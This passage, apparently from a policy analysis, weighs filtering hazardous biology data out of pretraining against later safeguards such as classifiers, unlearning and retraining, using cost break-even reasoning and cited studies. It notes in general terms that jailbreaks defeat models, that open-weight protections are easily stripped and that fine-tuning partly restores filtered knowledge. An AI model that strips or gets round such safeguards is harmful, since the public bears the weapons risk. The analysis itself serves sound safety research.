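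The value of q is much more doubtful. No published experiment shows whether filtering kept a leading model below a hazard threshold, so 0.8 is a guess, and probably too high. Chen and colleagues' filtering cut their model's above-chance accuracy on weapons-related questions by only a third. That third isn't an estimate of q, because a model just above a threshold might fall below it after losing only a little knowledge, while a much stronger one could lose most of its specialist knowledge and still be dangerous.

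For this reason, p and q tend to move in opposite directions. As models improve, more of them cross the threshold, but a smaller share of those crossings are narrow enough for a filter to prevent. A developer can expect filtering to save 24 percent of R if p is 30 percent and q is 0.8, or 20 percent if p is 100 percent and q is 0.2. Either saving would justify spending $110 million on filtering if the alternative is a $1.1 billion retraining. If retraining is its cheapest acceptable remedy, a developer that is certain to cross the threshold can expect filtering to save money even if q is only a little above 0.1.

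Filtering more broadly raises q, but it also raises F. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the model mainly lost ability in ordinary chemistry and biology. Broader filtering also has diminishing returns, at least in protein models. Maiwald and colleagues removed the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the training collection, and the loss of a model with 650 million weights rose by 0.102 on viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 42 times as many entries, raised the loss by 0.161. The narrow filter had nearly two-thirds of the effect of the broad one, though broad filtering seemed to add more as the models grew.

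A filter for one hazard also does nothing about the others. If a developer filters out virology data and the model then proves too good at hacking, the developer has paid F and still needs a remedy.

### Counting harm to outsiders

So far, F and R include only the developer's own costs. If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, nearly all the damage falls on people other than the developer. Amodei describes this as an externality and fears that competing companies will be tempted to save money by removing their classifiers.

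To include outsiders, let H be the expected harm to them that remains after the later remedy but that filtering would have avoided:

F < p × q × (R + H)

For a leading developer with p at 100 percent, q at 0.8, $50 million safeguards and a $110 million filter, filtering is worthwhile for society if H is more than $87.5 million. That is equivalent to about a 1 in 11,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the safeguards leave a larger risk than that, and the filter would have removed it, society benefits from the filter even though the company loses money on it.

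Nobody can measure a risk that small, so the calculation can't settle the question. It does show that we can't rely much on the result "filtering never pays" once we count other people's losses. But filtering can also harm outsiders. F includes the sales a company loses because its model is worse at biology, but not the harm to patients who wait longer for a vaccine because researchers lacked the full model. A broad filter could do more harm in this way than it prevents.

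### Combining remedies

The rule treats filtering and later remedies as alternatives, but a developer will often use several. If the developer would run classifiers on the filtered model anyway, perhaps because of other hazards, the filter doesn't save the $50 million. Its value then comes from the extra protection it gives when a classifier fails, which is part of H.

A developer can also try the cheapest remedy first. Suppose that it spends $8 million on unlearning, has a one-in-four chance of passing the relearning tests, and retrains if it fails:

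R = $8 million + 0.75 × $1,100 million = $833 million

The break-even p for the $110 million filter then rises from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. A higher chance of success would make filtering beforehand even less attractive. Removable modules also reduce R, because the developer can delete the hazardous knowledge without a second training run, but the developer has to pay for the modules in advance.

Combining filtering with another remedy doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information about hazardous biology to filtered training data, in the hope that a model trained on it would be harder to teach the correct information later. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with obvious errors, then mixed these documents into the second phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn from real papers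 afterwards, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. Circuit breaking did add protection to a filtered model. Developers should therefore test the whole combination before relying on the extra layer.

### When filtering only postpones a crossing

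A filter that keeps one model below a threshold may not do the same for its successor. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time, because more capable models will be better at using information they find or receive after training.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would give attackers only limited help, since people could use the same tool themselves. O'Brien now thinks that argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien could already write code, but by autumn 2026 was getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automated experiments around the clock. An agent that can read the papers, plan the work and correct its user's mistakes may be dangerous even if it never learned the facts in training.

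A postponed crossing should count for less than a prevented one in the break-even rule. Suppose filtering stops 80 percent of crossings in the current model, but half of those crossings happen in the next model instead and cost just as much to fix. If postponement has no value, q falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the break-even p for the $110 million filter rises from 12.5 to 25 percent.

But postponement usually has some value. The developer can use the extra year to improve its classifiers, and governments can improve the screening of DNA orders. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Postponement is worth much less if another company publishes an equally capable unfiltered model in the meantime.

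### The case for always filtering

People who work on open-weight models make the clearest case for filtering by default. O'Brien and colleagues argue that removing concerning data should be the first step in preventing dangerous capabilities, because protections designed for hosted models are trivial to remove from open ones. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, team member Yarin Gal calls open-weight models a "massive challenge" for AI safeguards, and his colleague Stephen Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training. Casper's claim is too strong, since the group's filtered models did improve after fine-tuning on hazardous papers. But nobody can recall published weights, so even a partial barrier is valuable if it is in place before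 publication.

The argument also applies to closed models, because their safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months. A model that had never learned the hazardous material would have been less useful to a malicious contractor during that time, and would also be less useful to anyone who stole it. Filtering is also harder to abandon under commercial pressure, because a company can switch off its classifiers to save money but can't easily undo filtering once a model is trained.

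Filtering could also give regulators better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that if many kinds of tampering fail to bring out a capability, this is convincing evidence that the model lacks it. A developer relying on safeguards has to show that attackers won't find a way around them, which is much harder.

Approved scientists need not lose the knowledge that filtering removes. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and infer that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently instead of training the full version from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the model can consult a database of sensitive papers only when working for a trusted user. Either would reduce the $100 million in lost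 usefulness, which is most of F.

### The case for relying on safeguards

A leading developer will need classifiers even if it filters its training data, because filtering can't deal with hacking skill or with papers the model finds on the web. Once the classifiers exist, extending them to another subject takes fairly little extra work. The company can also update them within days of discovering a new jailbreak, whereas an improved filter has no effect until another training run.

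Classifiers also suit hazards that nobody foresaw. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, isolates unwanted concepts during pretraining. Its model scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it produced harmless images, compared with 0.31 for UCE, a method for removing concepts from a finished model. The study still concludes that developers will need methods that work after training, because new restrictions may arise once a model exists. For a hosted language model, a classifier can often meet that need without changing the weights.

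Amodei is a prominent defender of this approach. He accepts that people can jailbreak any model, so he favours classifiers as a second line of defence behind the model's own training. He says Anthropic has generally found them highly robust, even against sophisticated attacks, and he thinks they are worth the cost. He doesn't claim they are enough by themselves, and also wants transparency laws, screening of DNA orders and better defences against disease.

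This is a good argument against broad filtering of a closed model, especially one that biologists use. A filter wide enough to make a leading model unhelpful with weapons might remove much of what makes it useful for medicine, and agents with search tools could still recover some of the dangerous knowledge. It's a weaker argument against a narrow filter, which might cost around $10 million and would still offer some protection if the classifiers failed. It doesn't support publishing a dangerous model's weights.

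The large developers could do a lot to settle what remains in dispute by training a filtered and an unfiltered version of a fairly capable model, giving both the same search tools, and publishing how much each one helps people. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of work but reveal little about their pretraining, so outsiders don't know whether they do it.
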